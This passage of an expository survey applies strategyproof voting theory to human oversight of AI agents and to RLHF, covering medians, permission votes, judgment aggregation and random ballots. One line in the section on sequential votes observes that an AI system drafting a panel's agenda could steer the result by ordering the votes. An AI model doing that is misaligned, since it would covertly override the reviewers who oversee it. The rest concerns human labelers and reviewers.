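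The theorem no longer applies to time limits if stopping halfway is worse than either finishing or barely starting. Suppose the reviewer who wants 8 hours is thinking of a data migration that takes exactly that long and would break the system if stopped in the middle. This reviewer would prefer a limit of 1 or 2 hours to one of 4. If the reviewer honestly reports 8 hours, the median is 4, but falsely reporting 1 hour lowers it to 2, which the reviewer prefers.

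People may also want something, such as a prison, to be as far away as possible. Their preferences are then *single-dipped*, with one worst point and better options further from it. Engineers might have such preferences about the date of a risky restart, each wanting it far from their own shift. Everyone's favourite date is then the first or the last one available, so choosing the median favourite is a majority vote between those two.

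A designer cannot relax single-peakedness very far. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) identifies the largest sets of preferences under which these rules remain strategyproof. The preferences in these sets must satisfy a qualified form of single-peakedness that depends on how much power the rule gives each reviewer. At one extreme, a reviewer whose report never affects the outcome can have any preferences.

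With three options, preferences are single-peaked in the order continue, pause, roll back if nobody ranks pause last. Nobody on the panel of five in the earlier Borda example ranked pause last, so that panel could have taken the median of its members' favourites. Continue would have won, and the reviewer whose false report succeeded under the Borda count could not have changed the result.

### Separate votes on separate permissions

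Before deploying an agent, a panel may have to decide whether the agent can read customer data, use the internet and spend money. These three decisions allow eight combinations of permissions. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) studied rules for choosing any subset of a list of items. Under voting by committees, each item has its own winning coalitions, and the group accepts an item if one of those coalitions supports it. For instance, a five-member panel could require three votes for internet access and all five for spending.

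Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou proved that, on the domain of *separable* preferences, these are the only strategyproof rules under which any package can win. A reviewer's preferences are separable if whether they want to add an item never depends on which other items are in the package. Under these rules, a vote on internet access affects only internet access. If the reviewer's preferences are separable, their opinion of internet access doesn't depend on the other permissions, so they gain nothing by voting against it.

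Reviewers' preferences over an AI agent's permissions can easily violate separability. An agent that can both read customer data and use the internet could leak the data, while either permission alone is less dangerous. Suppose Ann wants to grant both, Ben wants only internet access, and Cara would accept either one but not both, with a slight preference for data access. If everyone votes honestly and the majority decides on each permission, Ann and Cara pass data access, and Ann and Ben pass internet access. The agent gets both, which Cara considers the worst result. By voting against both permissions, Cara can limit the agent to internet access.

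The designer could combine the two permissions into a single question with four answers. Reviewers could then express Cara's view, but with more than two possible outcomes, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again if reviewers might prefer them in any order.

*Aggregation* raises a similar doubt about judging a chatbot's responses separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk of harm, so people's views on one criterion can depend on another. Using issue-by-issue votes and medians in model training creates further difficulties, because the trained model has to generalise from the reports.

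### Acceptable or unacceptable

Sometimes reviewers care only whether the outcome is acceptable. For example, a panel might choose among six patches for an agent's software when any patch that meets the safety specification will do. Under approval voting, which Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn analysed in 1978, each reviewer approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins.

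In this case, a reviewer can't gain by voting dishonestly. If they approve exactly the patches they find acceptable and an unacceptable one still wins, the only changes they could make are to withdraw approval from acceptable patches or approve unacceptable ones. Neither would help an acceptable patch overtake the winner, provided that ties are broken in a fixed order.

The argument fails if a reviewer has three levels of preference. As in the earlier scoring example, someone who ranks continue first, pause second and roll back third has to guess how the others will vote before deciding whether to approve pause. Either ballot is consistent with that ranking, so honesty does not determine which one to cast. Real patches usually differ in speed and cost as well as safety, and a reviewer who cares about those differences faces the same choice.

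### What the safe questions have in common

The rules for time limits and permissions have the same structure. Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, describe each option by a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "lasts at least 4 hours" or "includes internet access". One option lies between two others if it has every property those two share. Preferences are single-peaked in a general sense if, whenever option B lies between a reviewer's favourite, A, and another option, C, the reviewer prefers B to C.

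If the domain contains enough of these preferences and every option can win, every strategyproof rule is a separate vote on each property. Reviewers vote for the properties of their favourite option. The winning coalitions must also be defined so that the chosen properties are consistent with each other, whatever the reviewers prefer.

This last requirement explains why unrestricted rankings cause problems. If no option lies between any two others, the relevant properties are "is pause", "is not pause" and so on. If three reviewers then each favour a different option, a majority rejects each of continue, pause and roll back, which leaves the agent with no instruction.

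Other thresholds do not solve the problem. Suppose each option has its own threshold, and a panel of five adopts an option when that many reviewers name it as their favourite. Any two thresholds must total at least 6, because otherwise two groups of reviewers could each get a different option adopted. Three thresholds must therefore total at least 9. But whenever three thresholds total 8 or more, the five votes can split so that every option falls short. No set of three thresholds avoids both failures. With only two options, thresholds that total exactly 6 avoid both.

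Nehring and Puppe also showed that, for an odd number of reviewers, majority voting on every property gives a consistent result exactly when any three options have a median, meaning an option that lies between each pair of them. Scales, packages of separate permissions and trees all meet this condition. For example, engineers might have to choose which saved version of a system to restore from a branching history, which is a tree. If three engineers prefer versions on three different branches, the median is the version where the branches meet.

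The hours on a clock face do not meet the condition. If three reviewers want an agent's daily restart at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., no single hour lies on the shortest paths between all three pairs, so the three times have no median. Nehring and Puppe proved that when some options lack a median, every strategyproof rule that treats all the options alike has a dictator. To choose the hour with a strategyproof rule and no dictator, a panel would have to favor some hours, or cut the clock into a line and assume that no reviewer's preferences run across the cut.

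The theorems apply to strict rankings of the outcomes alone. They don't cover approval voting, whose guarantee depends on reviewers being indifferent among all acceptable options, or rules with payments, which assume that people will trade outcomes against money.

### Judgments of fact

Reviewers often report what they believe to be true instead of what they want. For example, a panel might agree that an agent may continue if and only if a backup is complete and the agent has changed only the test system, and then judge whether each condition holds. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, examine when people have no reason to lie about such questions. Their example is a university committee that must decide whether a candidate is good at teaching and at research, and therefore deserves tenure. The incident panel's judgments can follow the same pattern.

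| | Backup complete? | Only test system changed? | Safe to continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion, even though all three reviewers agree on how the premises determine it. The panel can resolve the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion, in which case the agent continues, or by voting only on the conclusion, in which case it does not.

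Voting on the premises is open to manipulation. Cara believes it is unsafe to continue, and she can get the panel to reach that conclusion by falsely denying that the agent changed only the test system. Ben could do the same by denying that the backup is complete. If the panel votes only on the conclusion, neither has a reason to lie.

Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a person can, by misreporting, make the group's judgment on some proposition match their true one. A rule that lets people submit any consistent set of judgments is not manipulable exactly when the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on individual judgments about that proposition, and extra support never turns acceptance into rejection. If chains of logical entailment connect all the propositions, as they do here, only a dictatorship can meet both conditions, always give complete and consistent judgments,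 and leave every proposition open to acceptance or rejection.

Manipulability in this sense is an opportunity, and whether someone has an incentive to use it depends on what they care about. People who want the group's judgments to match their own have an incentive to use every such opportunity. But Dietrich and List point out that someone can believe a claim without wanting the group to accept it. The owner of an oil company may believe that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming and still prefer that a committee deny it, because acceptance would lead to higher taxes. Similarly, an engineer who privately thinks their own team's agent caused an outage could have a reason to lie, even in a simple majority vote on that one question.

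Voting on premises is strategyproof for people who care only about the panel's judgment on each premise. If they care only about the conclusion and everyone chooses their best strategy, both procedures lead to the same conclusion. Ben and Cara would each reject both premises, and the agent would not continue. The panel would then record that the backup was incomplete and that the agent had changed more than the test system, although a majority believed the opposite on both points. Engineers who later used that record to investigate the incident would start from two false findings.

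A vote on the conclusion alone avoids those false entries, but it leaves no record of the panel's reasons and can be less accurate. Dietrich and List cite earlier work on groups whose members are each more likely than not to judge each premise correctly. If the members' errors are suitably independent, deriving the conclusion from votes on the premises is more likely to give the right answer than voting on the conclusion directly. An incident panel may therefore have to give up some accuracy under honest voting to reduce the incentive to vote dishonestly.

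A supermajority requirement gives consistent judgments without creating opportunities for manipulation, but it leaves some questions unanswered. In the example, a contradiction involves four propositions: the two premises, the rule connecting them to the conclusion, and the denial of the conclusion. Suppose a panel of five accepts a proposition only if at least four members do. If the panel accepted all four propositions, each would have at most one rejection, so at least one member would have accepted all four, which a consistent member cannot do. However, if the panel splits 3–2 on whether the backup is complete, it reaches no judgment on that question, and the channel needs a default.

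Discussion might also help. Majority judgments are consistent if the reviewers can be ordered from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. Some political theorists think that deliberation moves groups towards a shared way of seeing a problem that makes such an ordering possible. Whether it does so on incident panels is an empirical question.

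### Safe votes in an unsafe sequence

The difficulty with building larger decisions out of safe two-outcome votes is that the whole procedure can have more than two possible outcomes. For example, if a panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against a third, each vote has two possible outcomes but the procedure has three. *Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002) discusses multistage votes of this kind and their paradoxes.

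Suppose Ann ranks pause first, then roll back, then continue. Ben ranks continue, pause, roll back, and Cara ranks roll back, continue, pause. As shown earlier, head-to-head majority voting has no winner with these rankings, because pause beats roll back, roll back beats continue, and continue beats pause.

| First vote | The winner then faces | Result if everyone votes honestly | Result if everyone plans ahead |
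|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or pause | Roll back | Roll back | Pause |
| Pause or roll back | Continue | Continue | Roll back |
| Roll back or continue | Pause | Pause | Continue |

If everyone votes honestly, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever orders the votes can obtain any of the three results. Planning ahead changes which order leads to which result. In the first row, reviewers can predict that roll back would beat continue in the second round but lose to pause. The first vote is therefore a choice between roll back and pause, which pause wins with the votes of Ann and Ben. Whoever sets the order can still obtain any result if they know whether the reviewers will plan ahead. An AI system that drafts the panel's agenda could do the same.

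Ben can also gain by being the only one to lie, as under head-to-head voting. In the first row, voting for pause in the first round prevents the rollback that Ben likes least.

Single-peaked preferences prevent cycles, but they don't stop a reviewer from manipulating a sequence of pairwise votes. Suppose Ann now ranks continue, pause, roll back, Ben ranks pause, roll back, continue, and Cara ranks roll back, pause, continue. These preferences are single-peaked because nobody ranks pause last, and pause beats each other option if everyone votes honestly. But if the first vote is between continue and pause, Cara can vote for continue, which then wins two to one. In the second round, Ben and Cara both prefer roll back to continue, so Cara gets her favourite. If the three had instead named their favourites on one ballot and taken the median, pause would have won. Cara could have changed that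 result by lying, but only to continue, her last choice.

A stop vote followed by a meeting about what to do next is also a sequence. A reviewer who wants to pause the agent, but would rather let it continue than roll it back, may vote against stopping for fear that the meeting will choose a rollback. The vote then understates how many people are worried about the agent. A channel can avoid this if what follows a stop is fixed in advance, for instance a one-hour pause after which the agent resumes, but whoever fixes it gains some of the power that the panel loses.

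### A package that every reviewer rejects

Issue-by-issue voting can produce a bad result even if preferences are separable and everyone is honest. Suppose three reviewers each see two permissions as slightly useful and one as dangerous, but disagree about which one is dangerous. The table shows the value of each permission to each reviewer, and a package's value to a reviewer is the sum of the values of the permissions in it.

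| | Customer data | Internet access | Spending | All three | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cara | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Majority vote | Grant | Grant | Grant | | |

Each permission passes by two votes to one, so the agent gets all three, though every reviewer would have preferred to grant none. No reviewer can improve the outcome alone, because each has already voted against the permission they fear, and voting against another would only block one they want. Strategyproofness rules out gains from one person's false report, but here all three would gain if they agreed to vote against everything. Dietrich and List mention a related result in which the winning combination is one that no voter chose. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker call this the paradox of multiple elections.

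The panel could add a final vote on whether to accept the whole package or grant nothing. In this case all three reviewers would reject the package and be better off. But the procedure would no longer be voting by committees, so by the theorem of Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou it would not be strategyproof.

For example, suppose there are two permissions. Ann values data access at 3 and internet access at 1, Ben values them at 1 and −3, and Cara at −3 and 1. If everyone votes honestly, both permissions pass, but Ben and Cara then reject the package and Ann gets nothing. If Ann instead votes against internet access, which she wants, the package contains only data access. Ben then joins her in accepting it, and Ann gets 3.

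## Training on human comparisons without rewarding false reports

Comparisons used for training are harder to protect from false reports than a vote on a time limit or a permission, which settles one known question. Labelers judge only a sample of responses, and developers rely on a fitted model for the rest. Two studies of this problem seem to disagree. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that existing methods reward some false reports, and that any method that never does so must sometimes perform very badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as labelers choose more consistently.

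### A labeler who exaggerates

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider k labelers and a model that must choose a response to each prompt. Each response is described by d numbers, called features. One feature might measure how detailed the response is, and another how cautious. Each labeler has a private weight for every feature, and their reward from a response is the weighted sum of its features. Each labeler compares n pairs of responses that someone else has selected. The labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic labeler answers as someone with different weights would.

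The noise in a labeler's choices shows how strongly they prefer one option. A labeler who picks b over a 56% of the time is close to indifferent, while one who picks it 95% of the time has a clear preference. A method that fits separate weights to each labeler can use this information, but the labeler can fake it.

Suppose two labelers have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0).

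| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second labeler's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| First labeler's apparent reward after reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Apparent total after that report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, a method that maximises total reward chooses a, which gives the first labeler 1/2. The first labeler is indifferent to the second feature but can pretend to dislike it by reporting (1, −1). The method then chooses b, which gives the first labeler 3/4 and the second labeler nothing. The first labeler favours b over a under either set of weights, but the false report raises how often they pick b from about 56% to 68%.

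Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that fits weights to each labeler and maximises a cautious estimate of the total reward. The same false report works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to maximise the reward of the worst-off labeler. Suppose the second labeler's weights are (1/2, 1/2). With honest reports, option *a* gives both labelers a reward of 1/2, while option *b* gives them 3/4 and 3/8, so the method chooses *a*. After the false report, *a* appears to give the first labeler no reward, and the method switches to *b*. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists explicitly modelling the differences between people as a defence against anyone who exploits an average. Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF both model such differences, which gives labelers something else to misreport.

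One strategic labeler can make the group lose almost all of its reward. Suppose ten labelers care only about the first feature, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about the second, with a weight of 1. Response a has almost one unit of the first feature and nothing else. Response b has 0.01 units of the second feature and slightly more of a third feature than a has of the first. Nobody cares about the third feature, so the group's true total reward is almost 1 for a and 0.01 for b. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, b appears slightly better and the model chooses it. The eleventh labeler gains 0.01, while the group loses about 99% of its reward. Replacing 0.01 with smaller values brings the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

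The lie works in this example because one labeler can claim as much weight as the other ten have together. If those ten also had weights of 1, the total for a would be almost 10 and the same lie would fail. A cap on reported strength therefore gives some protection in a group whose members have about equally strong preferences.

### The cost of exact strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward. Their proof turns a training method into a voting rule. It uses a single prompt and gives each candidate response its own feature, so that labelers' weights can express any ranking of the responses. Each labeler's favourite response is worth 1, their second choice 0.99 and every other response almost nothing. The voting rule takes these rankings and picks the response that the training method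 selects, so it is strategyproof if the training method is. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either the rule has a dictator or at most two responses can ever win.

Under a dictator, a group of five can lose nearly four-fifths of its possible reward. Suppose the dictator ranks x first and y second, and the other four rank y first and x last. The rule chooses x, which gives a total reward of about 1, when y would have given 4.99. A rule limited to two responses can do even worse, because everyone may agree that two other responses are far better.

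Randomizing does not improve the guarantee. Suppose each of the five labelers has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each and 4.95 in total. Picking a labeler at random and following their first choice gives a total value of only about 1. Under Gibbard's theorem for lotteries, a strategyproof method can mix such draws with rules that choose between two fixed outcomes. But if many responses could be the shared second choice, those two-outcome rules must give at least one of them very little chance of being chosen.

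The bound describes a worst case in which each person's favourite is almost worthless to everyone else and there is an excellent compromise. It doesn't show how common such prompts are.

### Fitting each labeler separately and taking medians

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, that can leave labelers with a small incentive to lie. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded choices most probable.

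1. Fit weights to each labeler's comparisons separately.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region of other weights that are plausible given the data. More comparisons make this region smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median for each feature. Considering every possible pick gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Value each policy according to the plausible median under which it does worst.
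5. Choose the policy with the highest such value.

As with time limits, the median limits the effect of exaggeration. The algorithm takes a separate median for each feature, and other ways of extending the median to several dimensions can behave differently. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* examines one of them, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. This point is not even approximately strategyproof in general, but when there are many users, a user can gain only a limited amount by misreporting.

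The incentive guarantee also requires the *hyperrectangle assumption*, under which the average feature values that policies can achieve form a box. The model can then raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. The best policy sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative, so labelers in effect decide each feature by majority vote. Someone who wants more detail but is outvoted cannot change the result by claiming to want it more. With each labeler's exact reported weights, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof.

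Labelers can manipulate medians when the available responses do not form a box. Responses a and b do not form one, because b has more of the first feature and less of the second. Suppose a third labeler with weights (4, 3) joins the first two. The honest median is (1, 1), so a scores 1 and b scores 3/4. If the first labeler reports (4, 0), the median becomes (4, 1), and b wins by 3 to 2.5. The first labeler again gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, although the other two prefer a. Such trade-offs are common in real responses, which can rarely be both as detailed and as short as possible.

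The box is also why the algorithm can avoid the 1/k limit. In the proof of that limit, every response has its own feature, so a policy that produces one response more often must produce others less often.

With finite data, the most a labeler can gain by misreporting is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

The number κᵢ is smaller when labeler i's comparisons are informative about every policy the algorithm might choose, not only the best one, because a false report could lead the algorithm to a different policy. Labelers cannot change κᵢ through their answers, since it depends only on the pairs they see. If κᵢ stays the same, quadrupling the comparisons per labeler halves the bound. The remaining incentive to misreport comes from estimation error. If a median is close to zero, an error can give it the wrong sign, and a labeler may protect against this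 by exaggerating in the direction they prefer.

If everyone is honest, the algorithm's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × C,

where C measures how well the labelers' data cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using medians instead of means, and it shrinks as more labelers join. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers. To double the number of labelers without increasing it, each person must judge roughly four times as many pairs, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. The policy approaches the optimum if both numbers grow and the number of comparisons per labeler grows fast enough. The same bound holds if labelers exaggerate but do not reverse their preferences, and similar results hold for tasks with several steps.

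The welfare guarantee is also limited because its proof treats the labelers as a random sample and assumes that the median of a large sample is close to the mean. This assumption holds for symmetric distributions, but not for skewed ones. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −4, the median is 1 and the mean is −1, however many people take part. The algorithm would then maximise a feature that lowers average reward. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (2016) shows that, even for symmetric distributions, some other estimators can estimate the mean more accurately than the median while still giving people no reason to lie.

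### Measuring a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask how to combine them once people have reported them. They also describe preferences by weights on features, but their model answers a stream of queries with two options each, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. For each query, let α be the features of the first option minus those of the second. The *impact vector* of a model is

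ψ = the average over queries of α × (the probability that the model picks the first option − 1/2).

The vector ψ measures how much the model's choices change each feature, on average, compared with choosing by coin flip. A labeler's gain over a coin flip is the sum of the entries of ψ, each multiplied by that labeler's weight for the feature.

Suppose the only query is a choice between b and a, with the features used earlier. Then α is (1/4, −1/2), and a model that always picks b has an impact of (1/8, −1/4). Compared with a coin flip, this model is worth 1/8 to the labeler with weights (1, 0) and −1/4 to the labeler with weights (0, 1).

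Two models with the same impact are equally good for every labeler, even if they answer individual queries differently. A designer can therefore choose an impact first, then look for parameters that produce it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex set, and that for each impact in the set's interior, there is a single set of parameters that produces it.

One way to choose the impact is to hold a separate vote on each query. The designer counts which option each labeler prefers but not how strongly, and extra support for an option never makes the model less likely to pick it. A labeler's welfare is a sum with one term per query, and their vote on a query affects only that query's term. An honest vote makes that term as large as possible, so the rule is strategyproof.

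A random ballot is a rule of this kind. Implemented literally, it would need a separate model for each labeler and a random draw to choose which one to use. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead average the impacts of the labelers' ideal models, weighted by each labeler's chance of being drawn, and find one set of parameters with that average impact. If the two labelers have equal chances, the resulting model picks a and b half the time each. The randomness in the model's answers replaces the draw, and every labeler's expected welfare is the same as under the draw. If the average impact lies on the edge of the achievable set, as it does when everyone agrees about everything, a single set of parameters can get arbitrarily close to it but not reach it.

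### Pooled labels as votes

Standard RLHF pools the labels and ignores who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the fitted model then has the same impact as a procedure that answers each query by picking a labeler at random and copying their label. The proof assumes that queries have the same distribution in training and in use. The result holds because, at the best fit, the model's predicted choices and the recorded labels have the same average effect on every feature.

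If labelers always pick the option they prefer, their pooled labels are votes, and RLHF becomes a separate, strategyproof vote on each query. If each labeler's share of the labels is also the same on every query, RLHF becomes a random ballot.

This seems to conflict with Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding that pooled training follows the Borda count and can reward false labels, but the panel of five shows why both results hold. As before, one of the two labelers who prefer "pause" to "continue" falsely labels "roll back" as better than "continue".

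| Fitted model's choice | Honest labels | After the false label |
|---|---|---|
| Pause over continue | 40% | 50% |
| Pause over roll back | 100% | 90% |
| Continue over roll back | 100% | 90% |

If the model always produces its highest-scoring response, the false label helps the labeler, because it moves pause from second place to a tie for first. But if the model faces these three queries equally often and answers them with the probabilities shown, the false label leaves the labeler worse off. They gain ten percentage points on pause over continue but lose ten on pause over roll back, and they care more about the second difference. They also lose on the third query.

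Real training falls between these cases. Halpern and colleagues describe it as shifting probability towards responses with higher Borda scores, by an amount that also depends on the model before training. The more heavily training favours the top-scoring response, the less we can learn about labelers' incentives from the strategyproof limit.

Labelers can also manipulate pooled RLHF if their choices are noisy. The first labeler in the earlier example honestly picks b over a 56% of the time. Picking b 68% of the time would serve them better, and 90% would be better still. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, exaggerating a little more always helps the labeler, so no level of exaggeration is best.

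Whether this counts as lying is debatable. A labeler who is told to pick the better response and always picks b, the one they prefer, has followed the instruction. The report is false only under the Bradley–Terry assumption that how often a labeler picks a response reveals how strongly they prefer it. If every labeler always picked the response they preferred, pooled training would reach its strategyproof limit. It also comes close to that limit when labelers are honest and have clear preferences on every query.

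### The cost of a random ballot in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated participants' weights from four sets of real choices and calculated how a random ballot would perform. The participants had no stake in the resulting rule, so the figures measure the performance lost by using the rule but do not show whether people would answer honestly under it.

| Dataset | What participants compared | Participants | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
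|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | Respondents with about 400 comparisons each | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two AI responses | 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons each | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 19 people involved in the programme, with 45 comparisons each | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | Annotators with 100 to 500 responses each | 0.41 | 41.8% |

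The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people who favour each option, so a margin of 0.60 means an average split of 80% to 20%. The last column gives the share of the best possible gain over a coin flip that the random ballot loses. The loss was smaller where people agreed more.

The random ballot, pooled RLHF and the model that maximised total welfare each left some of the 2,387 annotators of AI responses worse off than a coin flip would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a rule that maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. It protected the worst-off annotators but lowered average welfare, mostly because the minimum was hard to meet for a small number of people. The rule also uses the strength of reported preferences, and the researchers do not show that it is strategyproof.

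The losses in these datasets are moderate, but in theory they have no upper limit. Suppose one person out of ten gains 10 if the model picks x, and each of the others gains 1 if it picks y. Choosing x gives a total of 10, choosing y gives 9, and a coin flip gives 9.5 on average. A random ballot picks y 90% of the time, for an average of 9.1, which is worse than the coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed chances of being drawn, a random ballot can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible gain under some preferences, unless the measure of total welfare counts only one person.

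### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods studied | Two methods that fit separate weights to each labeler | Pooled RLHF |
| Can labelers overstate their preferences? | Yes, by choosing more consistently | Yes with noisy labels, no in the deterministic limit |
| Outcomes | In the 1/k proof, one response from many | Probabilities for many two-way choices |
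| Starting point for measuring welfare | Zero reward | A coin flip |

The studies agree that when labels are noisy, labelers can manipulate both pooled training and the two methods that fit separate weights. The strategyproof limit applies only to pooled training, where a perfectly consistent labeler cannot express a stronger preference.

Whether a rule can be strategyproof depends just as much on how many outcomes it chooses between. If it picks one response from many, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. The strategyproof rules of Wojtowicz and colleagues divide the model's behaviour into two-way choices. The median algorithm does much the same, because under the hyperrectangle assumption it decides separately whether to raise or lower each feature. This approach suits a system that repeatedly chooses between two patients better than it suits a chatbot, which writes one response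 from an enormous number of possible ones.

The two worst-case results also use different measures of welfare. In the example with ten people, the random ballot achieves 91% of the best total reward but does worse than a coin flip. If rewards are never negative, a random ballot with equal chances among k people always achieves at least 1/k of the best total, because each person has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that no strategyproof method can guarantee more. The 1/k guarantee no longer holds when a coin flip counts as zero, because some people can then have negative welfare.

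### What the linear model leaves out

Both studies assume that a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of features. A designer can make this assumption less restrictive by adding features. For example, someone who likes moderately long responses but dislikes very long ones could have a positive weight on length and a negative weight on length squared. The results of Wojtowicz and colleagues still hold after such an addition, but the median algorithm's incentive guarantee does not. That guarantee requires the achievable feature values to form a box, and they no longer do because a model cannot vary length and length squared independently.

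Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether adding squared features changed their conclusions. On the kidney data, the squared features improved predictions for 56 of 77 participants and raised average accuracy from 87.8% to 89.1%. If participants' true preferences included the squared terms, a welfare-maximising model that ignored them would lose about 1% of the possible welfare. The loss was 4% for the AI responses and lower for the other two datasets. These tests cannot detect a preference that depends on something none of the features measure. The researchers summarised the AI responses with 15 features and do not claim that 15 would be enough in practice. Their guarantees are also only approximate if training changes the features themselves.

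Both studies also add up welfare over separate prompts or queries, which leaves out preferences about a model's overall pattern of behaviour. For example, a labeler may want a chatbot to present two political positions equally often. They would then want one answer to favour the first position or not depending on the other answers, and voting on each query separately can give them a reason to misreport, as it did with linked permissions.

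Labelers also have only one chance to influence the model when the set of comparisons is fixed. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers platforms that keep collecting feedback and updating the model, such as navigation services that ask drivers about routes. Workers may misreport in one round to gain influence in later ones, and neither study's guarantees cover that incentive.

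## The case for randomizing the decision

Restricting the questions protects a channel from manipulation only if reviewers' preferences fit the restriction. A designer can instead accept any ranking and make the decision partly at random. A false report then changes the odds of each outcome, and the designer can try to set those odds so that lying always gives a reviewer worse odds than telling the truth.

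Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn reviewers' strict rankings into a *lottery*, which gives each option a probability of being chosen. A ranking alone may not show which of two lotteries a reviewer prefers. Someone who ranks continue first, pause second and roll back third might or might not trade a guaranteed pause for an even chance of continue or roll back. Gibbard therefore assigns each option a numerical value for each reviewer and compares lotteries by their expected value. A rule is strategyproof if no reviewer can raise their expected value by misreporting their ranking, for any values consistent with their true ranking. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, state the same condition in terms of probabilities: for every option, an honest report must give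 the reviewer at least as high a chance of getting that option or one they prefer to it as any false report would.

### Drawing a reviewer or a pair of options

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is equivalent to a random draw among simpler rules. Each of these either depends on one reviewer's report alone or chooses between two fixed options. The paper gives three examples:

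- Draw one ballot from a hat and choose the option it ranks first. This is a random ballot.
- Draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, using the rankings that reviewers have already submitted.
- Flip a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

Under a random ballot, one randomly drawn report alone decides the outcome, so a reviewer does best by naming their true favourite. If reviewers instead vote between two randomly drawn options, a false report can change the result only by helping the option the reviewer likes less. The draw does not depend on the reports, so nobody can influence it by lying.

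A rule that depends on only one report can still invite lies, for example by giving the drawn reviewer their last choice. Gibbard's full theorem therefore adds two conditions. When a reviewer moves pause up one place, past continue, the chance of a pause must not fall, and any increase must come entirely from the chance of continuing. If the move also changed the chance of a rollback, some reviewer with strong feelings about rollbacks would have a reason to misreport the order of the other two.

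Making a rule only slightly random does not get around the theorem. In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barberà (1977) proved that any rule that satisfies a unanimity condition and limits the role of chance is either dictatorial or open to manipulation.

### Why unanimity leaves only random ballots

Suppose the channel must also respect unanimity, meaning that an option every reviewer ranks first is certain to win. With three or more options, the only strategyproof rules are then random ballots, though some reviewers may be more likely to be drawn than others.

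This follows from the list of ingredients. If the draw could lead to a vote between continue and pause, a rollback would not be certain to win even if everyone ranked it first. If the draw could lead to a rule that sometimes picks one reviewer's second choice, no unanimous favourite would be certain to win either. Every rule in the draw must therefore pick some reviewer's favourite. Gibbard credits a version of this result to Hugo Sonnenschein. Brandt and colleagues state it with a weaker requirement, that each option be certain to win in at least one profile.

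Drawing one ballot at random never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice. In the earlier example, five labelers have different favourites but the same second choice, and all of them would rather have that second choice for certain than a random draw. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule for three or more options must have a dictator if it never produces a lottery that everyone would swap for another. Avoiding such lotteries while keeping the rule strategyproof therefore means giving up the random draw among reviewers that made the rule fair.

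The theorem does not cover reviewers who are indifferent between options. A rule can let one reviewer narrow the choice to their equal favourites and a second reviewer pick among those. Neither reviewer has a reason to lie, yet the rule is not a mixture of the simple kinds. Gibbard did not think this made the idea workable, because the rule still behaves like one of those mixtures whenever nobody is indifferent.

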